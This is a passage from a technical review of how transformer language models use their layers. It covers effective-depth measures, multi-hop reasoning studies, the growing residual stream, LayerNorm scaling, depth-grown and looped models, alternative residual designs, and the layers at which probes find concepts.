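For an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, both measures showed that every number, whichever step it belonged to, mattered about equally until the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. The 70B model behaved the same way. The results for a two-hop factual question were less clear, but again showed no sign of useful computation in the second half of the network. In Qwen 3 models, tokens mattered through more layers, but those from later steps still didn't matter any deeper into the network than those from earlier steps.

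Csordás and colleagues go too far in concluding from the arithmetic result that no composition is happening. Erasure shows when information has left a token, but the model may not use that information until much later. A model could copy all the numbers to the answer's position by the middle layers, then combine them there one step at a time. Erasing the original tokens would then stop affecting the answer at the same layer for every number. The skipping experiments make a long chain of such steps unlikely in the second half of the model, but they don't rule out a final step.

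### Harder benchmarks and long reasoning

Hu and colleagues compared effective depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 high-school mathematics contest. They also tested whether training on long written reasoning makes a model use more layers for each token, by comparing Qwen 2.5 base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. The table gives the layer where the average cosine similarity turns positive, before and after that training.

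| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 → 17 | 16 → 16 | 16 → 17 |
| 7B | 28 | 16 → 16 | 11 → 16 | 16 → 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 → 26 | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 → 42 | 46 → 42 | 46 → 46 |

In the two larger base models, the change comes three layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but no later on the much harder AIME24 than on GSM8K. In all four instruction-trained models, it comes earlier on AIME24 than on GSM8K. Training on long reasoning also makes little difference on AIME24, shifting the change by at most one layer on the cosine measure and at most two on the two logit-lens measures.

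Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more depth for harder problems, and that models trained for long reasoning do better because they reason over more text. The table is consistent with both claims. But the sign change only marks where one kind of update replaces another, so a model could do more composition below that point without moving it.

### Stories with a known number of steps

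The main evidence on the other side is *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, which Alicia Curth and three colleagues at Microsoft Research released in April 2026. It tests 29 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on family stories in which the answer depends on a chain of 2 to 10 relations, or hops. In a two-hop story, for example, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so Elizabeth is Michael's *daughter*. There are 100 stories for each number of hops, and none contain distracting details. The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, so the model can't write out any steps.

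In most of the smaller models, logit-lens accuracy started to rise at the same layer however long the story was, and it never rose very far. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it started to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones.

Composition would produce this delay, but so would slower accumulation of evidence. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a lead of 3, and each layer adds 1 to the right answer's score on an easy story but only 0.5 on a hard one. The right answer then takes the lead at layer 4 on the easy story and layer 7 on the hard one, even though no layer uses another's result.

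Curth and colleagues therefore also used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story, copied a single token's state from the original story into the changed one, and measured how far the original answer came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's. If $D$ is 3 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after patching, recovery is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Patching the changed word works until its information has moved to other tokens, and patching the last token works once the information has arrived there.

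In longer stories, information left the changed word at lower layers. When the original stories contained only brothers and sisters, the information also began to reach the last token earlier on average, but not when the relations were more varied. Pretrained models thus seem to use more layers on long stories mainly by starting sooner. A depth score would not rise as a result, and might even fall.

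This evidence is also limited because the researchers used at most 30 stories per setting, and only those where the change altered the model's top answer, whether or not that answer was right. A longer story has more words after the changed one that can pick up its information, so the earlier start may partly reflect story length rather than the number of steps.

### Training a model to use more depth

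Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA trains small additions to chosen weight matrices, in this case only those in the attention sublayers. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the same lengths as the training stories, but the results otherwise differed.

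| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Answers emerge at similar layers for all lengths | Answers to longer stories emerge later, above all in larger models |
| Patching | Longer stories start mixing information earlier and finish later | The same, over many more layers |
| Stories of 11–15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Accuracy falls |
| GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text (14.2 before) | 14.5 | Above 1,000 |

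The fully fine-tuned models provide the clearest evidence of adaptation. Information about the last relation reached the final prediction first, and information about the first relation arrived last, so the models seem to handle the relations in order. But these models could no longer produce ordinary language. Curth and colleagues suggest that they failed on longer stories because they already used their full depth on the training lengths.

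LoRA sometimes failed to preserve language ability, as when Pythia 410M's perplexity rose from 14.6 to 137. Success on the longer stories is also less impressive than their length suggests. Each family has only three generations, so long chains contain more siblings and may allow shortcuts.

Csordás and colleagues had much less success when they fully fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. Its later layers seemed to become more important, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer, and residual erasure showed no significant change. They used a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) one-tenth of the one in the family-story experiments. This milder training may not have changed how the model already used its layers.

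Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture evidently allows adaptive depth, even if ordinary pretraining produces little of it. Adding layers gradually during pretraining may help, since *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models trained this way use their depth more effectively.

### Why the studies disagree

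Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Hu and colleagues averaged their measures over all the tokens of an answer, most of which are easy. If 10 tokens in a 200-token solution settle six layers later than usual, the average moves by only 0.3 layers. Gupta and colleagues found that function words settle much earlier than content words, so the mix of words also affects the average.

Curth and colleagues make the same criticism of the depth score, but it applies less well there because Csordás and colleagues took the largest effects over positions rather than the average. Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, since one difficult token in an easy problem can raise it as much as a hard problem would.

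Different measures can give different results on the same text. When Curth and colleagues measured the size and cosine similarity of contributions on their own stories, pretrained models showed only small differences between short and long stories, and these varied between model families. The cosine measure can evidently miss differences that the logit lens and patching detect, which makes the flat results of Hu and colleagues less conclusive. In the fine-tuned models, cosine similarity was clearly lower for longer stories, a sign that the layers were adding more new content.

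Model size and accuracy matter too. In the family-story experiments, starting layers differ only in models that solve a reasonable share of the stories. But size alone does not explain the disagreement, because the depth score also stayed flat in Qwen 3 32B, which is larger than any model in those experiments.

Two studies from 2026 find signs of difficulty in the upper layers by using finer measures. Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, passed each intermediate state through the model's last few layers before decoding it. They compared easy and hard datasets in mathematics, code, logic and general questions across eight models. On the hard datasets, the predictions stayed at low confidence through more of the upper layers, whereas the plain logit lens hardly separated the two. They summed the missing confidence:

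$$\Omega = \sum_{k \geq i_0} (1 - C_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the confidence at layer $k$, and $i_0$ is the layer where confidence starts to rise. For Qwen 2.5 7B, $\Omega$ was 1.78 on easy coding tasks and 3.05 on hard ones. For a given model, $i_0$ stayed about the same across datasets. This could reconcile the conflicting results, because the boundary between stages may be fixed, as Hu and colleagues found, while the number of layers needed after it varies between predictions.

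But low confidence can raise $\Omega$ without any more computation. Ten layers at a steady 60% confidence give an $\Omega$ of 4, and ten at a steady 95% give 0.5, though neither confidence changes from layer to layer. Hard tasks may simply have less predictable next words. Lu and colleagues also used the number of final layers that best separated easy tasks from hard ones, which probably exaggerates the gap.

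Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured the layer at which the prediction for each token settles in reasoning models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, larger than most models in this literature. They counted a token as settled at the first layer where the logit lens distribution came close enough to the final one. In one worked example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the results after "+" and "=" and the final answer settled late. Answers with a larger share of tokens settling in the last 15% of layers were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and test.

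That correlation, −0.66 for one model on one test, comes from sorting answers into five groups and comparing the group averages, which hides most of the variation between answers. The settling rule also uses the first crossing, so a token counts as settled early even if its prediction later moves away again. The study is better evidence that depth varies between tokens than that harder problems need more depth. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer open-weight models may behave differently.

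### Moving the steps into the text

With chain-of-thought reasoning, a model can handle a longer problem by generating more tokens instead of using more layers per token. For example, once it has written "7 + 5 = 12", the 12 is available from the first layer onward in later forward passes.

We would therefore expect flat effective depth on written-out solutions even from a model that is good at composition. This weakens the negative evidence from GSM8K and AIME24, but it doesn't explain the flat depth scores on MQuAKE, where the model has to answer without writing out the hops.

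Csordás and colleagues point out that when a model writes its steps as text, training can correct each step directly, and turning an internal state into a definite word removes small errors. But they also note that a word carries far less information than a residual stream, and that a model learns to write out only the steps that its training text contains, where people rarely spell out every arithmetic operation.

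Difficulty does show up in how the internal state changes from token to token. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) tracks the state at a single layer, three-quarters of the way up, as a model writes its solution, and measures the path's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of different directions the state moves in. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this dimension is higher for a random problem from the hardest MATH level than for a random one from the easiest level 96% of the time. The measure separates the two levels almost as well using only the first fifth of the solution. Some of the difference may come from length, since longer solutions give the state more opportunity to vary.

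Lu and colleagues found a case where depth per token traded off against the number of tokens. After they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on grade-school maths, its average $\Omega$ per token rose, but its accuracy on easy competition problems fell from 69% to 55%. The model had stopped writing explanations and intermediate steps and was producing little except formulas. Losing the easy words raised the average $\Omega$, but the total $\Omega$ over the whole answer fell sharply.

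## Why do many late layers contribute little?

Late layers might contribute little because of the architecture, what the model is trained to predict, or how the model is built up during training. The main proposed cause in the architecture is that the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so a contribution of the same length makes less difference in later layers. Researchers test these explanations by changing one thing and retraining. They judge the result by the loss, by performance on reasoning problems, or by a measure of depth use, and a change that improves one of these doesn't always improve the others.

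### The stream outgrows its layers

Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything already in the stream. By Pythagoras, the stream's squared length grows by 1 each time, so its length after $n$ additions is $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 additions, the stream has length 10, and the next contribution is a tenth as long. To overwrite what is there, that layer would need to write a vector about ten times as long as the others, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out. The stream grows faster if the contributions partly point the same way.

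To keep up with this growth, later layers have to write longer vectors. If every layer adds a perpendicular vector 30% as long as the stream, the stream's length is multiplied by $\sqrt{1.09}$ at each layer. Over 80 layers, the stream grows about 31-fold, and the last layer has to write a vector about 30 times as long as the first layer's.

In a pre-norm transformer, every layer receives an input of standard size, so it can write a longer vector only if its weights are larger or the normalisation step passes on a larger input. Most training uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and Csordás and colleagues argue that this discourages later layers from compensating for the growth of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' outputs grow with depth, but more slowly than the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that models compensate mainly through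 the normalisation's *gain*, a learned factor that multiplies each entry of the normalised vector. Training the same model with and without weight decay would test whether weight decay has this effect.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) identifies a further obstacle, which is that normalisation removes the residual stream's length from each layer's input, so the layer cannot scale its output to match. If two tokens' streams point the same way but differ in length, the layer adds the same vector to both, and that vector changes the longer stream's direction less.

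The growth of the residual stream can't by itself explain the sharp fall near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. If every layer's contribution were perpendicular to the others and equal in length, a layer's share of the stream would drop by only 12% between layers 35 and 45.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, make the growing stream the root cause of weak late layers. (This is a different group from the one that shuffled the layers of Llama 2 7B.) Their argument is about how a layer responds to small changes in its input. For a pre-norm sublayer $f$,

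$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + f'\big(\text{Norm}(h_l)\big)\,\text{Norm}'(h_l)$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes every change through unaltered, and the second term is the sublayer's own response. Normalisation divides by the stream's length, so a change of a given size has a tenth as much effect on the normalised input when the stream is ten times as long. As the stream grows, the second term shrinks and the layer comes closer to copying its input. Sun and colleagues measured these derivatives in Llama 2 7B and found that those of the deeper layers were close to the identity.

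Their most useful experiment compares a pre-norm and a *post-norm* language model, each with 130 million parameters, that differ only in where they normalise. The post-norm model normalises the stream itself after each addition, $h_{l+1} = \text{Norm}(h_l + f(h_l))$, so the stream cannot grow. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any single layer after the first made little difference to accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the post-norm model, removing late layers reduced accuracy the most, while early layers could be removed with little effect. The placement of normalisation therefore affects which layers contribute most, at least at this small size.

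Returning to post-norm isn't an easy solution because deep post-norm models are hard to train. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes pre-norm as the most widely used way to stabilise them.

The mathematical part of the argument is less convincing. Sun and colleagues prove that the variance of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the stream's squared length, grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Their conclusion that very deep layers nearly copy their input depends on exponential growth. But with its constants set to 1, their growth formula makes the variance rise only with about the square of the layer number. The second term would then shrink to about 2.5% at layer 80, which is small but adds up over many layers. Exponential growth also fits poorly with weak late layers, because it requires each layer to add a constant share of the stream's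 current size.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. This reduces the input to half its usual size at layer 4 and to an eighth at layer 64. The layers then add shorter vectors to the residual stream, so it grows more slowly. Sun and colleagues report lower loss than with earlier normalisation methods in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. They advise against combining LayerNorm scaling with the common practice of initialising deeper models with smaller weights, because the combination reduces the benefit.

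The remedy may not make late layers matter more. Suppose again that all contributions are perpendicular, and that each layer's output is proportional to its input. With the scaling, the squared length after 100 layers is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} = 5.19$, so the stream's length is 2.28 instead of 10. But the next layer adds a vector of length only 0.10, which is 4.4% of the stream's length, compared with 10% without the scaling. Training may change these proportions, so the remedy has to be tested on trained models.

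### Building a model from the middle

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, released by Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues in December 2025, tests LayerNorm scaling, a proposed remedy for late layers that contribute little. They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, on 200 and 400 billion tokens. LayerNorm scaling lowered the depth score at 1.7 billion parameters, and at both sizes the predictions from intermediate layers came close to the final prediction earlier than in the ordinary model. By these measures, LayerNorm scaling made the late layers less important.

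Kapl and colleagues also tested two ways of growing a model during training. Both start with a small network, usually of four layers, and repeatedly insert four more in the middle. The new layers begin as copies of existing ones and then change as training continues. The methods differ in which layers they copy. With eight layers in place, the next step gives these sequences:

| Method | What it copies | Layers after the step |
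|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | The block of four just before the midpoint | 1 2 3 4 **1 2 3 4** 5 6 7 8 |
| LIDAS | The four layers around the midpoint | 1 2 3 4 5 6 **3 4 5 6** 7 8 |

LIDAS is Kapl and colleagues' modification of an earlier method, MIDAS. It places the copied layers after layer 6, which normally feeds layer 7. The finished models have the same architecture as a model trained at full depth from the start. Training is also 29% faster because much of it takes place while the network is small.

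The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models are below. "Primitives" are small artificial reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of the values assigned to variables.

| Training | Loss | Maths word problems | Primitives | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.75% | 34.84% | Baseline |
| LayerNorm scaling | 1.97 | 11.00% | 44.38% | Lower |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07% | 40.88% | Higher |
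| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59% | 47.34% | Higher |

Growing the models improved reasoning and raised the depth score, with almost the same loss. On a variable-assignment task, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more than the ordinary one.

This is the strongest evidence that the additive stream doesn't by itself explain why late layers contribute little. The grown models have the same kind of stream, training text and objective as ordinarily trained models, yet they use their late layers more. The gain in reasoning is less certain than the change in depth use. After further training on mathematical web pages, LIDAS's lead on word problems shrank from 4.8 points to 1.3, although both grown models stayed more than 10 points ahead on the primitives. At 360 million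 parameters, MIDAS did slightly worse on the primitives than the ordinarily trained model until it received that extra training.

A higher depth score is not a reliable sign of better reasoning. LayerNorm scaling lowered the depth score but raised accuracy on the primitives by almost 10 points, more than MIDAS did.

A model can also use more of its depth without performing a longer chain of different steps. Kapl and colleagues found that blocks of layers in the middle of a grown model can be swapped with little damage, and that the layers within each block have distinct roles that repeat from block to block. The late layers may matter more because they do another round of similar work.

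### Training on unpredictable text

Language models learn to predict every token of their training text, including many that nobody could predict. In "What is 47 times 83?", the numbers could have been almost anything, so the best prediction spreads probability over many numbers. The answer has only one correct value, which takes several steps to compute. Csordás and colleagues suspected that learning to predict the question takes up layers that the model could otherwise use to work out the answer.

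To test this, they trained 244-million-parameter models on artificial math problems, only some of which learned to predict the question. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layer weights at several depths. Sharing weights makes what an early layer has learned available to later layers, which could help with two-hop questions.

On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, accuracy was:

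| Model | Learns question and answer | Learns answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Removing the question from the training objective helped both designs, but MoEUT gained 27 points and the standard transformer only 7. So the objective seems to matter, and its effect depends on the architecture. Residual erasure showed that the models that didn't learn the question also used more layers on the answer. Even when both models learned the question, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer, but its reasoning was less accurate.

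This was a small exploratory experiment, with erasure results from only four examples. Leaving out the question also removes much of what the model has to learn, so some of the gain could come from freed capacity in general and have little to do with late layers. Vompa and Tammet's deduction models are better evidence that the objective matters, because adding a training task made previously useless extra layers valuable.

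### Running the same layers again

Looped models take weight sharing further by repeating a block of layers many times, which adds depth without adding parameters. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines four of them: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops. It finds that each loop often goes through much the same stages as an entire ordinary model, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction, instead of the stages being spread across all the loops. In the converted Llama, separate layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones.

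In three of the models, the internal states quickly settled into a fixed cycle, in which each layer produces the same state as it did one loop earlier. Only Ouro's states kept drifting. Once a model reaches this cycle, another loop has no net effect, although each layer in it may still change the state a lot. Measuring the size of each layer's contribution would therefore make all these layers look active.

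The residual stream also grew without limit in randomly initialised pre-norm looped models that did not receive the original input again at each loop. Its direction hardly changed in later loops because the layers' updates were too small to turn such a long vector, so the model looked as if it had settled when it hadn't. Adding the original input at every loop usually prevented this. These results don't show that looping improves reasoning.

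*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence on accuracy, but only for small looped models trained on artificial tasks. One task asks whether a path connects two points in a network. Accuracy stays at chance until the number of loops reaches the number of links in the path, then rises abruptly. This pattern is partly built in, because a mask lets each point receive information only from its neighbours, so information can travel at most one link per loop. The results on longer paths are more informative. When it ran more loops, the model solved problems with longer paths than those in training, which ordinary models with a fixed number of layers barely did. On nested true-or-false expressions and on relations described in text, which had no such mask, accuracy rose gradually. On these two tasks, the looped models came within two points of fixed-depth models that had at least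 four times as many parameters, so looping gave an advantage in size but not in accuracy.

The training objective also mattered. Chen computed the loss only on the answer after the last loop. Computing it after every loop made the wider models worse on longer paths, perhaps because a model that has to give its best answer at every loop has less room to store unfinished results.

### Should the stream grow?

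Two approaches from 2026 keep separate layers but are based on opposite conclusions about the growing stream. In a June paper, Figliolia and Millidge remove the influence of this growth. Their network stores the stream's length separately from its direction. It removes the part of each layer's output that is parallel to the stream, rescales the rest to a standard length, and then applies a learned limit on how far the result can turn the stream.

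They first tried multiplying each layer's output by the stream's current length, but training became unstable. Early in training, a layer's output tends to point the same way as its input, so each layer lengthens the stream by some percentage. A gain of 10% per layer would multiply the length about 2,000 times over 80 layers. Removing the part of each output that is parallel to the input prevents this compounding.

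The new design reduced training loss, especially in the deepest models. It also made the layers' contributions similar in size throughout the network, but the design largely guarantees that. The lower loss, not this similarity, is therefore the evidence that late layers do more useful work.

In *LayerRoPE* (October 2026), Srivastava and Kanan argue that growth is useful because it gives each layer information about its position in the stack. In 16 open models, they found that the normalisation gains change systematically with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the MLPs get larger from layer to layer, and their direction rotates by about 143 degrees in total. They interpret these changes as a code for the layer's position, much as some models encode a token's position by rotating its vectors.

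The larger gains have a simpler explanation, though. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that if weight decay limits the size of the other weights, a model can compensate for the growing stream by raising its gains. A layer in an ordinary transformer also has no evident need for a signal of its position, because its weights are already specific to it. Such a signal makes more sense in a looped model, which uses the same weights at several depths, and Chen's model does receive one. To show that ordinary models use a position code, researchers would have to change that code without changing the size of the layers' inputs.

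Srivastava and Kanan's practical results don't depend on this interpretation. Their method replaces the separate gains with shared ones that a simple formula scales and rotates at each layer. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and theirs had lower loss than pre-norm, post-norm and LayerNorm scaling at every size up to 1.3 billion parameters. They estimate that it reaches the loss of the largest pre-norm model with 3.4 times less computation. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 52.6%, compared with 48.0% for pre-norm and 50.9% for LayerNorm scaling. These benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and common sense, so they provide little evidence about multi-step reasoning.

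In very narrow models of up to 512 layers, the new method's loss kept falling almost steadily as layers were added, while LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Models trained with the new method scale down each layer's input and scale up its output, which makes the norm of the residual stream much larger than usual. LayerNorm scaling also reduces the input to late layers, so the two methods differ mainly in how they treat the output. Together with Figliolia and Millidge's result, this suggests that the stream's norm matters less than whether each layer's output grows with it.

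LayerNorm scaling did better in this comparison than in Kapl and colleagues' larger models, where it didn't reduce the loss. Learning rates may explain some of the difference. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *DepthBench* that LayerNorm scaling worked best with a learning rate five times that of ordinary pre-norm, so comparing the two at the same rate can put LayerNorm scaling at a disadvantage.

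### More than one path through the layers

Other designs replace the single running sum. *Hyper-connections* keep several streams, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of them and writes its output back to each with a different weight, and the streams also mix between layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes this as a kind of memory from which layers can selectively retrieve earlier results. *Attention residuals* let each layer select directly from the outputs of all earlier layers by taking a weighted average of them as its input. The weights add up to one, so the input doesn't grow as outputs accumulate.

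Wang and colleagues compared these with eight other designs in models of about 400 million parameters. They made the models narrower as they added layers, to keep the number of parameters from growing. They repeated the layer-skipping test and counted how often skipping a layer in the last three-quarters of the network strongly changed a later layer's contribution. They also swapped pairs of layers and counted how often this changed the loss by more than 15%.

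| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effects of skipping | Strong effects of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The last two columns are for the 32-layer models. Extra depth made the pre-norm model slightly worse but improved the other two, which kept improving up to 70 layers. LayerNorm scaling and other changes to normalisation did not produce consistent gains from depth. These results are better evidence than a depth measure alone, because loss and dependence between layers changed together.

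The skipping percentages may not be fully comparable across designs. In a pre-norm model, the difference between two successive states is what a layer added, but with attention residuals the difference can also reflect a change in how the next layer mixes earlier outputs. The swapping test avoids this problem by measuring the loss. It shows that layer order matters more in the new designs, as expected if later layers build on earlier ones, but it doesn't show what the layers compute.

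The deeper models also predicted solutions to mathematics problems better. But Wang and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to existing solutions and didn't have the models generate their own, so this is another improvement in loss. Going from 16 to 70 layers also raises the computation needed to process a prompt by almost half and more than doubles the memory needed to store it.

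The advantage is less certain in larger models. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections showed no clear gain. Hyper-connections can also become unstable in training, so a constrained version mixes the streams only by averaging them. Repeated averaging makes the streams more alike. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% of the other's at every layer, the difference between them shrinks to about 1% after 20 layers. Wang and colleagues found that the constrained version's streams became nearly parallel and its loss stopped improving beyond 24 layers.

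A form of attention residuals that groups earlier outputs into blocks to save computing resources had a different problem. The first eight layers of the 32-layer model drew almost entirely on the original token vectors and hardly built on one another. The block form had its lowest loss at 20 layers.

More streams may still help if layers can use them separately. *GHC* (2026) reports that one version of hyper-connections did not improve when it went from four streams to eight, because each layer still read a single mixture of the streams. Letting different parts of a layer read different mixtures reduced the loss further.

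Some large open-weight models already use these designs. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 uses a form of hyper-connections, and Kimi K3 uses attention residuals with blocks. Neither the small-scale results nor measurements on Llama 3.1, which has a single additive stream, show how these two models use their depth. Applying the logit lens to such models also requires choosing what to decode, because there is no longer one running state. Wang and colleagues applied it to the mixture that each layer reads in their attention-residual model. The prediction sometimes moved closer to its final form and sometimes further away as layers retrieved earlier outputs, whereas in a pre-norm model it approaches that form steadily.

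## Where in the network should one expect to find a concept?

To detect or change a concept inside a model, one has to choose which layers to examine, and the choice depends on what depth does. If layers form a strict hierarchy, each concept first appears at a definite layer, the most abstract concepts appear last, and a deeper model computes a given concept at the same layer *number* as a shallower one. If groups of layers share each job and late layers mostly refine the prediction, a concept should form over a broad span of layers, at about the same *fraction* of the depth in models of different sizes. In that case, states near the top should tend to represent the words the model is about to output.

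A concept can be present across many layers even if the model builds concepts hierarchically. The residual stream is a running sum, so a feature stays in it until a later layer erases it or other content obscures it. If layer 12 of an 80-layer model computes a feature for sarcasm, and later layers neither erase nor obscure it, a probe could detect sarcasm after any of layers 12 to 80. The layer where a concept first appears is therefore better evidence of how the model builds it than the range of layers where it is present.

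### Decodable, used or first computed

"The concept is at layer 20" can mean that a probe can detect it there (it is *decodable*), that changing it there changes the model's output (it is *used*), or that layer 20 computes it first (it is *first computed*). Suppose layer 20 retrieves the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, and layer 45 uses that fact to choose a language. A probe could find "Italy" from layer 20 to the last layer, but erasing it would change the language only if done between layers 20 and 45.

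The layer where a probe first succeeds also depends on the test sentences. A probe for negative opinions can succeed in the earliest layers on "a dreadful film", because the word "dreadful" is itself negative. On "I have rarely been so glad to find an exit", it can succeed only after the model has combined several words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) gives direct evidence that a model can carry a readable concept without using it. The paper's tool, the *Jacobian lens*, is a logit lens with a correction for each layer, $\text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)W^{out})$. The matrix $J_l$ gives the effect, averaged over 1,000 texts, of a small change in the stream at layer $l$ on the final stream at the same token and later ones. The lens therefore lists words that a state tends to make the model say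 at some point, not only as the next word.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens readings about equally often in both tasks, but the model used the language's lens direction only when naming an author.

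The researchers also found information that the model used but the lens did not show. When Claude continues a text with regular line breaks, it can break its own lines at about the right width. During this task, number words never appeared in the lens readings, and swapping the number directions changed nothing. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model needs information about the language to write Spanish and about length to break lines. It evidently holds such information in more than one form, so finding one direction for a concept doesn't locate every copy of it.

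### What probes find in the middle layers

If the most abstract and useful features appeared last, the final layer should give the best summary of a text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). The tasks involve sorting texts into categories, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. The paper tested each layer's output in models that included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

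In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. This alone is weak evidence that intermediate layers are better, because there are many of them and only one final layer. If a model's 24 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, some earlier layer would still beat the last one 23 times out of 24. The average scores are better evidence. Using an intermediate layer raised them by 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task, which for most of these models is predicting the next word.

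This counts against a hierarchy that extends to the final layer, but it doesn't show where particular concepts form. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) investigated this using probes on factual, emotional and inferential tasks in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes succeeded on simpler tasks in shallow layers but typically needed deeper layers for more complex tasks. This delay could come from composition or from a slower build-up of evidence, as with the family stories in an earlier section.

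Adding noise to the input, or storing the model's weights less precisely, could also mean that probes first detect a concept in a deeper layer, even though neither change makes the concept more abstract. The "depth" of a concept therefore partly measures how hard it is for a given model to recognise the concept in a given text.

### From objects to analogies

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) compared several levels of abstraction within the same models. The simplest test was whether a classifier could read an object's properties, such as being edible, from the model's internal state as it processed a short phrase such as "An apple". The next level covered facts about pairs, such as whether a church and an organ are related or whether a particular animal would eat a particular food.

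The hardest test used analogies. A classifier had to distinguish valid ones, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", from invalid ones, such as "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both contain two sensible pairs, so the classifier can tell them apart only from information about how the pairs relate to each other. The table shows where each kind of information was easiest to read, with the percentage of network depth in brackets.

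| Information | Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Llama 3.3 70B, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of one object | 2–7 (7–25%) | Not compared here |
| Relations between two objects | 8–12 (29–43%) | 12–16 (15–20%) and 25–33 (31–41%) |
| Analogies between two pairs | 10–15 (36–54%) | 12–16 (15–20%) and 25–33 (31–41%) |

The smaller model fits a hierarchy in its lower half, where properties come before relations and relations come slightly before analogies, although the last two overlap. Even the analogies are easiest to read by about the middle of the network. If the upper half builds further levels of abstraction, these tests don't measure them.

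Distance in the text also changed the depth at which the concept was easiest to read. Bogdan added about 100 words of identical filler after each phrase and read the state at the filler's last word. Information about the original phrase was still present, but the best layers for reading it were now deeper. The shift occurred because attention had to carry the information further to reach the position the classifier read, not because edibility had become more abstract.

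In the larger model, relations and analogies each had two peaks with a dip between them, which one wouldn't expect from a single hierarchy of abstraction. Bogdan suggests that the model may have one hierarchy for the immediate phrase and another for the wider context, or that it uses the context to update its first reading of the phrase, but calls both ideas speculative. Some of the datasets were also very small, with 60 word pairs in one test and 50 original analogies in another. And the model's level of abstraction may not have dropped where classifier accuracy dips, because a dip only shows that information has become harder to read in a simple way.

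### A middle phase, measured two ways

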